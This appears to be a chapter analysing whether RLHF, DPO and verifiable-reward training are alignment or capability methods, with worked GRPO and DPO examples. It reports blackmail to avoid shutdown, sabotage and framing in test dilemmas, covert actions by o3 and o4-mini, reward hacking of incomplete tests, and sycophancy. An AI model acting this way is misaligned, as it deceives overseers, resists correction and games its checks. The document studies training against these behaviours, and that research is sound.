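Preference learning bases its rewards on human judgments, while training with verifiable rewards uses an automatic check. If InstructGPT's contractors had preferred longer answers or a more formal tone, the reward model would have learned to favour those, whereas a verifier for arithmetic rewards the right number regardless of anyone's preferences. Zhang and colleagues list four features that make a task suitable for training with verifiable rewards: a clear true answer, a fast automatic check, the ability to check many attempts, and a reward that closely tracks correctness. They cite "Verifier's Law", the proposal that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Mathematics and programming meet the conditions well, but open-ended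 questions, including many about values, do not. For example, two careful people can disagree about whether an assistant should mention a user's drinking, and there is no known result for a program to compare the answer with.

Developers also want different behaviour from the two kinds of training. Preference learning typically teaches a model to be polite, refuse some requests and admit uncertainty, while RLVR teaches it to plan, check its work and try another approach. These aims can conflict. Zhang and colleagues cite MathIF, a test of whether reasoning models obey instructions, on which scaling up reasoning often made models perform worse, especially in long answers. That loss of obedience would be surprising if RLVR were simply another way of making models do what users intend. Zhang and colleagues also write that base models tend to improve more smoothly under reinforcement learning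 than heavily aligned models, whose habits of formatting and obedience may interfere. The evidence is mixed, however, as another study they cite, by Huan and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning on maths tended to preserve or even improve instruction-following.

Finally, researchers judge the methods by different standards. OpenAI judged InstructGPT mainly by whether contractors preferred its answers, and DeepSeek judged R1-Zero by its accuracy on contest problems. A model can do well by only one of these standards, as R1-Zero did with answers that were accurate but hard to read.

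The division is useful because these differences let a reader predict what data a training run needs, what its developers hope to change and which scores they will publish. These predictions will usually be right for ordinary RLHF runs on chat answers and ordinary RLVR runs on maths problems.

### Mixed sources of reward

The two sources of reward overlap more than these typical cases suggest. Some developers now train reward models to reason before giving a verdict, often through reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, as Zhang and colleagues describe. The reward model compares two answers, explains its reasoning and picks one, and it receives a reward if its choice matches the label. When people supplied the labels, this reward measures whether the model predicted a human preference. The trained reward model can then score another model's answers in preference learning. Liu and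 colleagues place this work in their alignment branch, although the training uses verifiable rewards.

Human judgment also contributes to training in mathematics. In early work, experts marked the individual steps of solutions, and Lightman and colleagues found that reward models trained on these marks were more reliable than those trained only on final results. Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, used a verifier to separate right answers from wrong ones and a reward model to rank the right ones. This ranking also gives GRPO a training signal when every answer to a question is correct.

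Other rewards come from neither preferences nor a known answer. Test-time reinforcement learning has a model answer a question many times and rewards the answers that agree with the majority. With rubric rewards, a model grades an answer against written criteria, which can serve either conduct or capability. These methods have no obvious place in a classification with only two sources of reward, even though their purpose is often clear.

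The benchmarks overlap as well. A diagram in Zhang and colleagues' introduction plots RLHF, DPO, RLVR and a possible future method, "open-ended RL", against time and "task solving capacity". The caption describes RLHF and DPO as methods for human alignment, but the diagram compares them with RLVR by how well they solve tasks. By that measure, an alignment method looks like an early and weaker version of a capability method, and learning to refuse a dangerous request does not count as an improvement.

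### Alignment training without preference judgments

A more serious problem is that preference learning is only one way to train a model's conduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several others that Anthropic tested on its Claude models. The company had found that models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

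When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the great majority of its data for making the model helpful, honest and harmless was RLHF data from ordinary chats. None of it showed the model using tools to act on its own. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether this training, or the training meant to increase capabilities, had encouraged the blackmail. They concluded that the main cause was the lack of such examples. Chat data had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but not for models that read email and took actions.

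The team first tried SFT on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well. They then measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Transcripts that showed only the right action lowered the rate a little, and transcripts that also included the model's ethical reasons lowered it much more. To get these, the team added instructions about values when generating the answers and removed those instructions before training.

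The most efficient dataset consisted of chats in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gave careful advice without facing a dilemma itself. Claude drafted the answers and then rewrote them to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
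| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | About 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Larger set with ethical reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without the final rewriting step, the rate was 19%. Training on the advice data also gave the best results on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

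None of this training used a person's or a model's judgment of which of two answers was better. The team did try selecting transcripts of the dilemmas with the preference model Anthropic used for RLHF, but this worked even worse than selecting them with a model that checked only whether Claude had behaved well. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model was poor at judging appropriate conduct in this setting. If so, a developer who relied on preference learning alone could have rewarded the wrong answers.

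The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave admirably. As in pre-training, the model learns to predict the text and receives no reward. Training on a large set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

These experiments come from one company, mostly on its small and mid-sized models, and the tests cover a limited set of scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues do not present the methods as a replacement for good reinforcement learning or expect them to stop a model from learning to hack its rewards. But the results still show that "alignment" and "preference learning" are different categories. SFT on ethical advice and training on stories about well-behaved AIs are alignment in the narrow sense, and a survey whose alignment chapter covers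 only RLHF and DPO leaves them out.

Textbooks can avoid the problem by covering safety separately from any algorithm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives PPO and DPO a chapter each in a part on reinforcement learning methods. It covers the safety training pipeline and the trade-off between helpfulness and safety much earlier, in a section of the opening chapter on how language models work. Readers therefore have less reason to assume that safety training consists only of preference learning.

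One could keep the division by defining preference learning more broadly, as any training that reflects people's views about good conduct. Training based on Anthropic's constitution would then count, because people at the company chose its contents. But so would SFT on polite answers, and the term would no longer identify a method. The claim that preference learning is for alignment would be true mainly by definition.

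### Preference learning and task performance

Besides changing conduct, preference learning can raise or lower task performance, depending on the model, the data and the task. According to Liu and colleagues, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that RLHF improved results on nearly all their language-processing evaluations and was compatible with specialized skills such as Python programming and summarization. Researchers usually cite task scores like these as evidence for RLVR. InstructGPT, by contrast, did worse on some tasks after RLHF, a loss known as an alignment tax.

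Some developers use preference learning specifically to improve reasoning. Zhang and colleagues list 27 open models trained with reinforcement learning, from DeepSeek-R1 to releases in September 2025. Three were trained with mixed preference optimization, which includes learning from preferred and rejected answers. It is the only algorithm listed for one of the three, InternVL3, which handles text, images and video. The preferred answers in such training may simply be the correct ones, in which case developers are using preference learning to improve capability.

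DeepSeek-R1 shows why the effects of preference learning and verifiable rewards are hard to separate. In Liu and colleagues' table, it scores 79.8% on AIME and 65.9% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, compared with 71.0% and 50.0% for R1-Zero. For R1, DeepSeek added example answers, further RLVR and preference reward models, so the scores do not show how much each contributed. The preference stage may have affected capability as well as style, so the whole gain cannot be credited to verifiers just because the benchmarks measure capability.

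### Sorting by purpose

The division still holds if a taxonomy sorts methods by what people use them for. Developers usually choose RLHF to get a better-behaved assistant and RLVR to get a model that solves harder problems. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF also improved programming, but by this standard it was still an alignment technique, because the improvement was a side effect. The survey writers probably had this kind of sorting in mind. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, introduce RLHF and DPO by saying what developers adopted them to do.

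Sorting training by purpose also has practical value because it lets developers ask whether harmlessness training is keeping up with capability training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues separate the environments used for each and warn that capability environments are growing and changing quickly, so developers cannot assume that the usual harmlessness data will keep working as well as before. To test whether more variety would help, they added tool descriptions and more complex background instructions to harmlessness exercises built around simple chats. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were of no use in answering them. With these exercises in the mix, the model improved faster on tests designed to tempt it to misbehave.

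However, the purpose of training depends on the particular run and its data, and the same method can serve several purposes. In Tülu 3's single RLVR stage, the maths problems were meant to improve capability, and the instructions with checkable constraints were meant to make the model do as users asked. Kutasov and colleagues' dilemma training counted as alignment because of the conduct it taught. They ran most of the experiments with SFT because it was quicker, but report similar effects from reinforcement learning with the same prompts and suitable rewards.

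The statement that RLVR is for capability is therefore a generalization about the tasks developers have chosen, and in 2025 it was a fair one. Zhang and colleagues list 43 fixed datasets for reinforcement learning, of which 14 cover mathematics, 10 code, 6 science and related subjects, 7 agent tasks such as web search, and 6 a mixture. They have no category for honesty, safety or any other aspect of conduct. A developer who wrote a reliable check for one of those could already use it with GRPO. The algorithm would be the same, but a survey organized by purpose would have to put that training run in its alignment chapter.

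## The view that training on verifiable rewards is an alignment technique

Some reviews classify all reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as alignment, including training on school mathematics. They rarely argue for this classification, and several seem to use "alignment" as another word for post-training. A better argument would use the broad sense of "alignment" and cite the work of developers who have found ways to check a model's conduct.

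### Reviews that use the label

Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, divides language-model training into pre-training and "alignment training". He introduces alignment training as fine-tuning on human feedback to make a model helpful, honest and safe. The chapter on alignment training covers RLHF, DPO, RLVR and rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which a model generates several answers and is trained on the one a reward model scores highest.

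RLVR fits the chapter better than it fits the introduction. Its reward comes from a program, and Krishnamurthy describes its role as enforcing logical correctness. His example is nanochat, a small open-source project for training chatbots. Its optional RLVR stage uses grade-school maths problems, which have little to do with honesty or safety. RLVR is probably in the chapter because the two-stage scheme has nowhere else to put a method that comes after pre-training. Krishnamurthy also groups the four methods by a shared mathematical objective, but that concerns how they work rather than their purpose.

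Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "alignment" even more loosely in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*. The caption to their overview diagram calls everything in it "post-training alignment methods", although the applications it lists are reasoning, mathematics, agents and code. They also count reasoning and agent development as part of "LLM alignment", and describe the reward in reinforcement learning as human or automated "preference feedback", a description that would treat unit test results as preferences. Replacing "alignment" with "post-training" in these passages would not change their comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning.

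*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) is a mixed case. It starts from the alignment problem, which it defines as making a model's outputs reflect human values, preferences and intentions, and presents reinforcement learning as the main way to address it. But in discussing individual methods, it credits RLHF with improving alignment and RLVR with improving reasoning.

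The 2026 version of their survey explicitly separates alignment, where people judge whether an answer is desirable, from reasoning, where the test is whether an answer is valid, and it places RLVR under reasoning. Srivastava and Aggarwal add that the two interact, since better reasoning can reduce made-up facts and alignment training can affect how a model presents its reasoning. In a closing statement of their own opinions, they recommend supervised methods or DPO for safety and RLVR or similar training for reasoning. They blame much of the loss of performance in general-purpose models on combining the two aims in a single reward. Despite the opening, their position is close to the view that RLVR is a capability technique.

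One of Srivastava and Aggarwal's results is at best weak evidence for the opposite view. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, Tülu 3's 70-billion-parameter model scored 63.8%, the second-highest of the seven models they compared. They suggest that verifiable rewards may have helped by directly encouraging factual accuracy. But the verifiers in Tülu 3 checked maths answers and compliance with explicit constraints, not whether statements about the world were true. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which went through RLHF and DPO, scored 62.9%, less than one point lower, and the two models also had different training data. Comparing Tülu 3 just before and just after its RLVR stage would provide much better evidence.

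### Whether RLVR rewards individual steps

Srivastava and Aggarwal's July 2025 version also described RLVR as giving step-wise feedback, meaning a reward for each step of the reasoning. That would matter to the argument about alignment, because rewarding sound steps would teach a model something about how to reason honestly. When only the final answer is rewarded, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof.

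As usually defined, training on verifiable rewards doesn't reward individual steps, because the verifier checks only the finished answer. Rewarding each step is a different method, called process supervision, which normally needs a trained model to judge the steps.

Srivastava and Aggarwal correct this in some places in the 2026 version. Their introduction now says that the reward often depends on the final answer or a working program. In the chapter on RLVR, they define the reward as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and warn that a proof with one typo earns as little as nonsense. But in a later comparison of methods, they still write that RLVR rewards intermediate steps, and they use this to explain why it works so well. In the RLVR chapter, they also credit Tülu 3 with checking "intermediate execution traces", which does not match the recipe its developers published.

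The confusion may come from the word "step-by-step". RLVR does teach models to write longer and better step-by-step reasoning, but the reward comes at the end rather than after each step.

To support the claim, both versions report that training on a single example raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.8% to 72.5%. They cite *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), by Yiping Wang and colleagues, who are not the survey team discussed earlier. That paper's main result is that training on one problem raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model that specializes in mathematics, from 36.0% to 73.6% on a set of 500 competition problems. The GPT-3.5 figures are probably a mistake, since OpenAI has not released that model's weights and an outside team could not have trained it this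 way. Even the Qwen result would not support the claim about steps, because the reward in that experiment depended on the final answer.

### The case for the label

In the broad sense, alignment means making a model do what its developers or users intend. Someone who asks for the sum of a column of figures wants the right total, and a verifier rewards that. A reward model may instead learn to reward whatever tends to please people. Krishnamurthy describes sycophancy, the habit of agreeing too readily with users, as a by-product of preference training. A program that checks a number against the right answer does not have this weakness, so on such tasks it arguably represents the user's intention more faithfully than RLHF can.

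Inverse reinforcement learning can make the argument more precise. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain people's behaviour, such as their choices between answers. RLHF does both, first inferring a reward model and then training against it. RLVR needs only the training step, since the developer already knows what counts as success. RLVR is therefore an easy case of alignment if alignment means getting a model to act on the right reward, but not a case of it if alignment means working out what people want.

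A verifier is also only as good as its author's description of the goal. Suppose a developer wants a function that sorts any list and tests it on three lists. The tests specify the right output only for those three, so a function that fails on other lists can still earn the full reward. Srivastava and Aggarwal claim that RLVR eliminates reward hacking because a model cannot trick a compiler, but they later warn that models will exploit gaps in an incomplete set of tests.

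Another problem is that the broad sense covers almost everything. Developers intend their models to translate French, write working code and solve competition problems, so nearly any successful training makes a model do what someone intended. Calling RLVR alignment in this sense is accurate but does not distinguish it from SFT on a French textbook. The view is more interesting if verifiable rewards can train what people usually mean by alignment, such as following instructions, telling users unwelcome truths and refusing to help with crimes. Developers have tried this in several ways.

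### Instructions that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark built on 25 kinds of instructions that a short program can check. A prompt may require at least 400 words, a certain number of bullet points, an answer entirely in lower case or one without commas. The benchmark has about 500 prompts. Zhou and colleagues chose this design partly because human raters are slow and expensive, and models that grade other models have biases.

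The same programs can provide a reward. Tülu 3's developers used them this way, but the largest model gained only one point on IFEval. It had already been through SFT and DPO, so it had little room to improve.

When a prompt contains several constraints, the developer must decide how much to reward partial success. Suppose a user asks for exactly three paragraphs, no commas and the word "harbour" in the title. One answer meets two of these constraints and another meets none. An all-or-nothing reward gives both 0, so GRPO does not favour either. A reward equal to the share of constraints met gives them 0.67 and 0, so training makes the first more probable.

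Srivastava and Aggarwal give a similar explanation for one of the larger differences in their survey. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters started at 23.2 on IFEval and reached 26.3 with DPO and 37.3 with UNA, which can fit a model to numerical scores instead of pairwise choices. They think numerical scores helped because a score can show that an answer met two of three constraints, while a pairwise choice shows only which answer was better. This is plausible, but the comparison does not test it separately.

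Training on checkable constraints can also produce a model that has learned only those constraints. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* with IFBench, a benchmark of 58 new constraints. Leading models that did well on IFEval often scored below 50% on IFBench. The researchers then used RLVR to train models on a wider range of constraints, kept separate from those in IFBench. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model rose from about 82% to 92% on IFEval, and from about 29% to around 45% on IFBench. The model had therefore learned something about obeying constraints in general, though much less than one would infer from its IFEval score alone.

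Models trained this way sometimes met the constraint but neglected the task. For example, a model asked for a condolence note containing the word "river" three times might include the word three times but offer no condolences, and the note would still receive the verifier's maximum score. Pyatkin and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a score from a preference reward model, so preference learning again handled the part of the request that a program could not check.

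Verifiable rewards train a model to follow instructions, which is alignment in the broad sense, but they do not depend on whether the instructions are harmful. For example, a program that counts words gives the same reward for a 200-word thank-you letter and a 200-word phishing email.

### Rubric rewards

Counting words cannot verify most good conduct, so a rubric breaks it into yes-or-no criteria. A model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the answer gains or loses a set number of points for each one it meets.

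OpenAI used this format on a large scale in *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a test of how models handle conversations about health. The team worked with 262 physicians, who wrote 48,562 distinct criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is its total points divided by the highest possible total. Some criteria concern medical facts, while others concern conduct, such as whether the model admits uncertainty or sends someone to a doctor when it should.

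HealthBench is a benchmark, but the same calculation can supply a reward. As an example, suppose a user plans to sell jam at £4 a jar, with costs of £5 a jar, and asks whether the plan looks good. The developer wants an honest and useful reply, and writes four criteria. The model in training produces four answers:

| Criterion | Points available | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
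| Says that the plan loses money on every jar | +5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation | +3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suggests a workable change | +2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Calls the finances sound | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Total | | 10 | 7 | 5 | −4 |
| Score (total ÷ 10) | | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| GRPO advantage | | +1.05 | +0.48 | +0.10 | −1.63 |

The highest possible total is 10, because an answer can avoid the penalty. The mean score is 0.45 and the standard deviation 0.52, which gives the advantages in the last row. Training makes answer A more probable and answer D, the flattering one, much less probable. Answer C is blunt and not very helpful, but it tells the user the truth, and training makes it slightly more probable. A rater who liked encouragement might have preferred D to C, and RLHF would then have trained the model towards D and away from C.

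In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards of this kind. They used about 20,000 prompts in medicine and a similar number in science. For each prompt, a strong language model used a reference answer to write between 7 and 20 criteria, and marked each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A smaller model graded the answers, and the team compared two ways of using the rubric. In one, the grader judged each criterion and a formula added up the weights, as in the jam example. In the other, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single overall score.

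The first version of the paper reported a relative improvement of up to 28% on a 1,000-question part of HealthBench, compared with training in which the grader gave an overall rating without a rubric. The best results came from a grader that used the rubric but weighed the criteria itself and gave a single overall score. This fits slightly poorly with the idea that a rubric helps by replacing judgment with adding up points, though the written criteria still seem to have helped the grader judge. Because the scores reflect medical knowledge as well as conduct, the gain cannot be credited to alignment alone.

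### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's deliberative alignment applies a similar idea to safety. In *Deliberative Alignment* (December 2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues described it as the method used to train the company's o-series reasoning models for safety. It starts with a written policy on which requests a model should refuse, which it should answer, and how.

Anthropic's earlier Constitutional AI method also used written principles. As Srivastava and Aggarwal describe it, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using the principles, and a feedback model then applies the same principles to pick the better of two answers. The resulting preferences train the final model, which does not need to recall the principles. Deliberative alignment instead teaches the model the policy itself, so that it can reason about the policy when it receives a request.

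Training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model gets a prompt and the relevant part of the policy, and writes its reasoning and an answer. A judge model that also has the policy discards poor examples. The team then removes the policy from the prompts and uses the remaining examples for SFT, which teaches the model to recall the rules without seeing them. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the judge scores each answer against the policy. Guan and colleagues hid the model's reasoning from the judge so that training would not encourage reasoning that merely looked good. People wrote the policy, but neither stage needed people to write or rank answers.

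The first public results came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, and reported that teaching the model to reason about safety rules had made it more robust. On difficult prompts, including attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, o1-preview gave safe answers 93.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. A model can score well on such a test by refusing everything, so the figures for harmless requests matter as much. On harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones, o1-preview complied 93% of the time and GPT-4o 91%. But o1-preview was also a better reasoner in general, and the comparison does not separate the effect of teaching it the safety rules from that of better reasoning.

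In 2025, OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research used deliberative alignment to reduce covert behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained o3 and o4-mini on a short set of principles they had written, which told the models not to deceive people or act covertly, and to report conflicts openly. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The trained models also wrote more often that they might be taking a test, and the team found that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model thinks nobody is testing it.

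In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues removed their instructions about values before SFT, much as in the first stage of deliberative alignment. Their training used no reward, so it provides little evidence about verifiers.

Deliberative alignment is the best evidence that a developer can write down what conduct is acceptable, check answers against that text and use the result as a reward. Its second stage uses the same loop of answering, checking and updating as RLVR, and its aim is alignment in the narrow sense.

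### When the checker is a model

Critics can reply that none of this is verification. A unit test gives the same result every time, while a model that checks an answer against a rubric or a policy makes a judgment, which it learned partly from human preferences. The critics are right by the surveys' definitions. Krishnamurthy requires a "deterministic programmatic verifier", and Srivastava and Aggarwal put training in which a learned model checks the answers in a separate category. By these definitions, rubric rewards and the second stage of deliberative alignment are closer to RLHF with a model in place of the human judges.

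Srivastava and Aggarwal treat a human rater's score as the true value plus random noise, which averages out as the number of ratings grows. They treat a model's score as the true value plus a bias that depends on the answer, such as higher scores for confident prose. More data does not remove this bias, and training selects for answers that benefit from it. This overstates the contrast, because people share biases too, and InstructGPT's developers warned that their models had learned the preferences of a particular group. But the point about training holds for any fixed grader that makes systematic mistakes.

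Two grading mistakes would be enough to spoil the jam example. Suppose answer D praises the plan warmly and adds that the user should "keep an eye on margins". The grader counts this as a statement that the plan loses money and overlooks the praise for the finances. D's score rises from −0.4 to 0.7. The group's mean becomes 0.725 and its standard deviation 0.18, so D's advantage is now −0.14, and C's falls from +0.10 to −1.26. Training now discourages C, the blunt, honest answer, more than any other, although the grader judged C correctly.

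Defenders of rubrics can accept that the grader is a learned judge and still argue that it is better than an ordinary reward model because it answers a narrower question. "Does the answer say that the plan loses money?" leaves less room for taste than "Which answer is better?" The errors are also easier to find. A developer who sees that D earned five points for the first criterion can read the answer, notice the mistake and rewrite the criterion, whereas a reward model outputs one number with no explanation. A program could check some criteria, such as the jam calculation. In HealthBench, Arora and colleagues found that the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

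A rubric's total score can be unreliable even when each question is narrow. If a grader is right 95% of the time on each criterion and its errors are independent, it gets every item right on a four-item rubric 81% of the time and on a ten-item rubric 60% of the time. Each error matters less in a longer rubric, but the errors may also be related, as in answer D, where the same warm tone could have caused both errors. People must still choose the criteria and their weights, because no program can establish that false reassurance should lose an answer six points instead of three.

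Whether a reward is verifiable is therefore partly a matter of degree. A grader needs almost no judgment to check that a response "gives the emergency number", and a developer could use a text search instead. Checking that it "responds with appropriate sympathy" depends almost entirely on the grader's judgment. The criteria that matter most for narrow alignment tend to need this kind of judgment, so the training that best fits the name "alignment" usually has the least verifiable rewards.

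## The view that both are one method with different rewards

RLHF on chat answers, RLVR on school mathematics and the second stage of deliberative alignment all use the same loop of answering, scoring and updating. Some researchers therefore regard preference learning and RLVR as one method with different rewards. Their reasons are that one formula covers both and that developers now use both to train the same model.

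### A general formula for post-training

Besides introducing GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* gave a general formula for the change that a training method makes to a model. Wang and colleagues built the revised version of their survey, whose title no longer mentions alignment, around this formula:

∇J = average over (x, y) from D of [ (1/|y|) · Σₜ GC(x, y, t) · ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ]

Here x is a prompt, y an answer and |y| the number of tokens in the answer. π is the probability the model gives to the token yₜ after the prompt and the earlier tokens. ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that token more probable. GC, the gradient coefficient, sets how far to move in that direction. A positive coefficient makes the token more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and zero has no effect. Researchers call a formula like this a policy gradient because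 "policy" is the usual term in reinforcement learning for a system that chooses actions, which here are tokens.

According to Wang and colleagues, training methods differ in the source of the answers (D), the gradient coefficient, and a stabilizing term that keeps the model from changing too far or too fast.

In SFT, people or another model write the answers in advance, and DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs. In RLHF with PPO and in RLVR with GRPO, the model being trained writes the answers, and it writes new ones as it changes. *DeepSeekMath* tested the effect of the answers' source by training a 1.3-billion-parameter model only on correct answers to maths questions. One run used only answers the model wrote before this training, and the other used answers from its latest version. The two runs did about equally well at first, but the one with fresh answers ended clearly ahead on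 both benchmarks.

The stabilizing term can take several forms. PPO, for example, reuses a batch of answers for several updates, and it divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Suppose the developer allows this ratio to range from 0.8 to 1.2. If a token with a positive advantage has a ratio of 1.3, PPO sets that token's coefficient to 0.

A KL penalty acts more gradually. GRPO adds β · (π_ref/π − 1) to each token's coefficient, and *DeepSeekMath* sets β at 0.04. A token twice as probable as in the reference model gets 0.04 × (0.5 − 1), or −0.02, and one half as probable gets +0.04, so the penalty pushes each token back towards its probability in the reference model. RLHF with PPO instead subtracts the penalty from the reward before computing the advantage, so the stabilizing term and the coefficient are not entirely separate.

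### The coefficient for a single answer

SFT gives every token of every example answer a coefficient of 1, so the only judgment about quality comes from whoever chose the examples. Pre-training also gives every token a coefficient of 1.

A developer can instead have the model write several answers and train it only on the correct ones. Correct answers then have a coefficient of 1 and wrong ones have a coefficient of 0, so the model learns nothing directly from its mistakes.

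GRPO trains the model on both correct and wrong answers. In the earlier example, where a model answered a question correctly two times out of eight, the advantage was +1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. These are also the gradient coefficients, as long as the model has not changed since it generated the answers and there is no KL penalty.

DPO's coefficient depends on how well the model already separates the two answers in a pair. Each answer has an implied reward of β · log(π/π_ref), and the margin is the preferred answer's implied reward minus the rejected answer's. The coefficient has the size

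β / (1 + exp(margin))

and is positive for the preferred answer and negative for the rejected one. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so the margin is zero. With β at 0.1, the coefficients are +0.05 and −0.05. If the margin rises to 1, they shrink to ±0.027. If it is −1, because the model has moved towards the rejected answer, they grow to ±0.073. *DeepSeekMath* leaves out the β at the front, which gives ±0.5 at zero margin, but a developer can cancel this constant factor by changing the learning rate.

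| Method | Source of answers | Source of judgment | Coefficient for a good answer | Coefficient for a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Example answers | Whoever chose the examples | 1 | – |
| Training on correct samples only | The model's own answers | A verifier | 1 | 0 |
| GRPO, 2 of 8 correct | The model's own answers | A verifier or reward model | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| DPO, β = 0.1, zero margin | Usually a fixed set of pairs | People, a model or a verifier | +0.05 | −0.05 |

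These values apply to a whole answer before length normalization, which is the division by |y| in the formula. After normalization, each token of a wrong GRPO answer has a coefficient of −0.0058 if the answer is 100 tokens long, but −0.00058 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong answer less. The Allen Institute for AI removed this bias when training its open model Olmo 3 by dividing by the total number of tokens in the batch instead. Standard DPO does not divide by length.

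The sizes are hard to compare across methods because developers choose a separate learning rate for each stage. GRPO's +1.73 is about 35 times DPO's +0.05, but learning rates can differ by as much. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a post-training recipe from Amazon, used a peak learning rate for SFT 50 times its rate for reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The signs are more informative, because SFT raises the probability of whatever is in its data, whereas GRPO and DPO also lower the probability of answers that did badly.

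The formula also shows that some methods with different names are equivalent. REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992, uses the reward itself as the coefficient. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, REINFORCE makes the same updates as training on correct samples from the current model, which researchers usually call a kind of fine-tuning.

RLHF and RLVR can be equivalent in the same way. Suppose a reward model, rather than a verifier, had given two of the eight answers a score of 1 and the other six a score of 0. GRPO would have computed the same coefficients and made the same changes to the language model. The run would be called RLHF instead of RLVR only because the scores came from a reward model.

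DPO can also use either kind of judgment. *DeepSeekMath* describes DPO's reward as human preference in general, but allows a rule to be used for mathematics. In the paper's experiments, DPO used a rule and GRPO used a reward model, the opposite of the usual pairing.

### Other attempts at unification

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, derived a shared objective for SFT and reinforcement learning. Training maximizes

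average reward of the model's answers − μ · KL(π_demo ‖ π)

where π_demo is the distribution that the example answers came from and μ sets the weight of the penalty. The KL penalty in RLHF averages over the model's own answers. This one averages over the example answers, and the only way for training to reduce it is to make those examples more probable, which is what SFT does. The update therefore has a reinforcement learning term and an SFT term. With μ at zero, only reinforcement learning remains.

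Lv and colleagues split the update into four parts: a mask that switches off unsafe updates, like PPO's limit on the ratio; the advantage; the gradient of the token's probability, ∇π, which is the same in every method; and a probability that the method divides by. SFT divides by the current model's probability for the token, which gives less probable tokens more weight. A token with probability 0.01 gets a factor of 100, and one with probability 0.5 gets a factor of 2. Since ∇π/π equals ∇ log π, this is the same SFT update as in Wang and colleagues' formula, with a coefficient of 1. Some methods that apply reinforcement learning to stored solutions divide by 1 instead, because the developer does not know how probable the text was for whoever wrote it. Dividing by 1 is stable but introduces bias.

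A shared objective does not show much in itself, because any two objectives can be added together. Experiments are needed to show whether the two kinds of training work well together. Lv and colleagues tested a method that chooses between them for each question. The model tries the question several times. If it does well enough, it learns from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. Otherwise, it learns from an example solution through SFT. For Qwen models, the method used SFT only when every attempt failed, a case where GRPO gets no training signal. For Llama models, it used SFT when two or fewer of eight attempts succeeded. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, the method scored 7 points higher on AIME 2024 than the best of the alternatives, which included SFT followed by GRPO.

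This is good evidence that SFT and RLVR can share a training run, at least in mathematics. It is less relevant to preference learning. The reward in the objective can be any score, including one from a reward model, but Lv and colleagues' table of methods does not include DPO.

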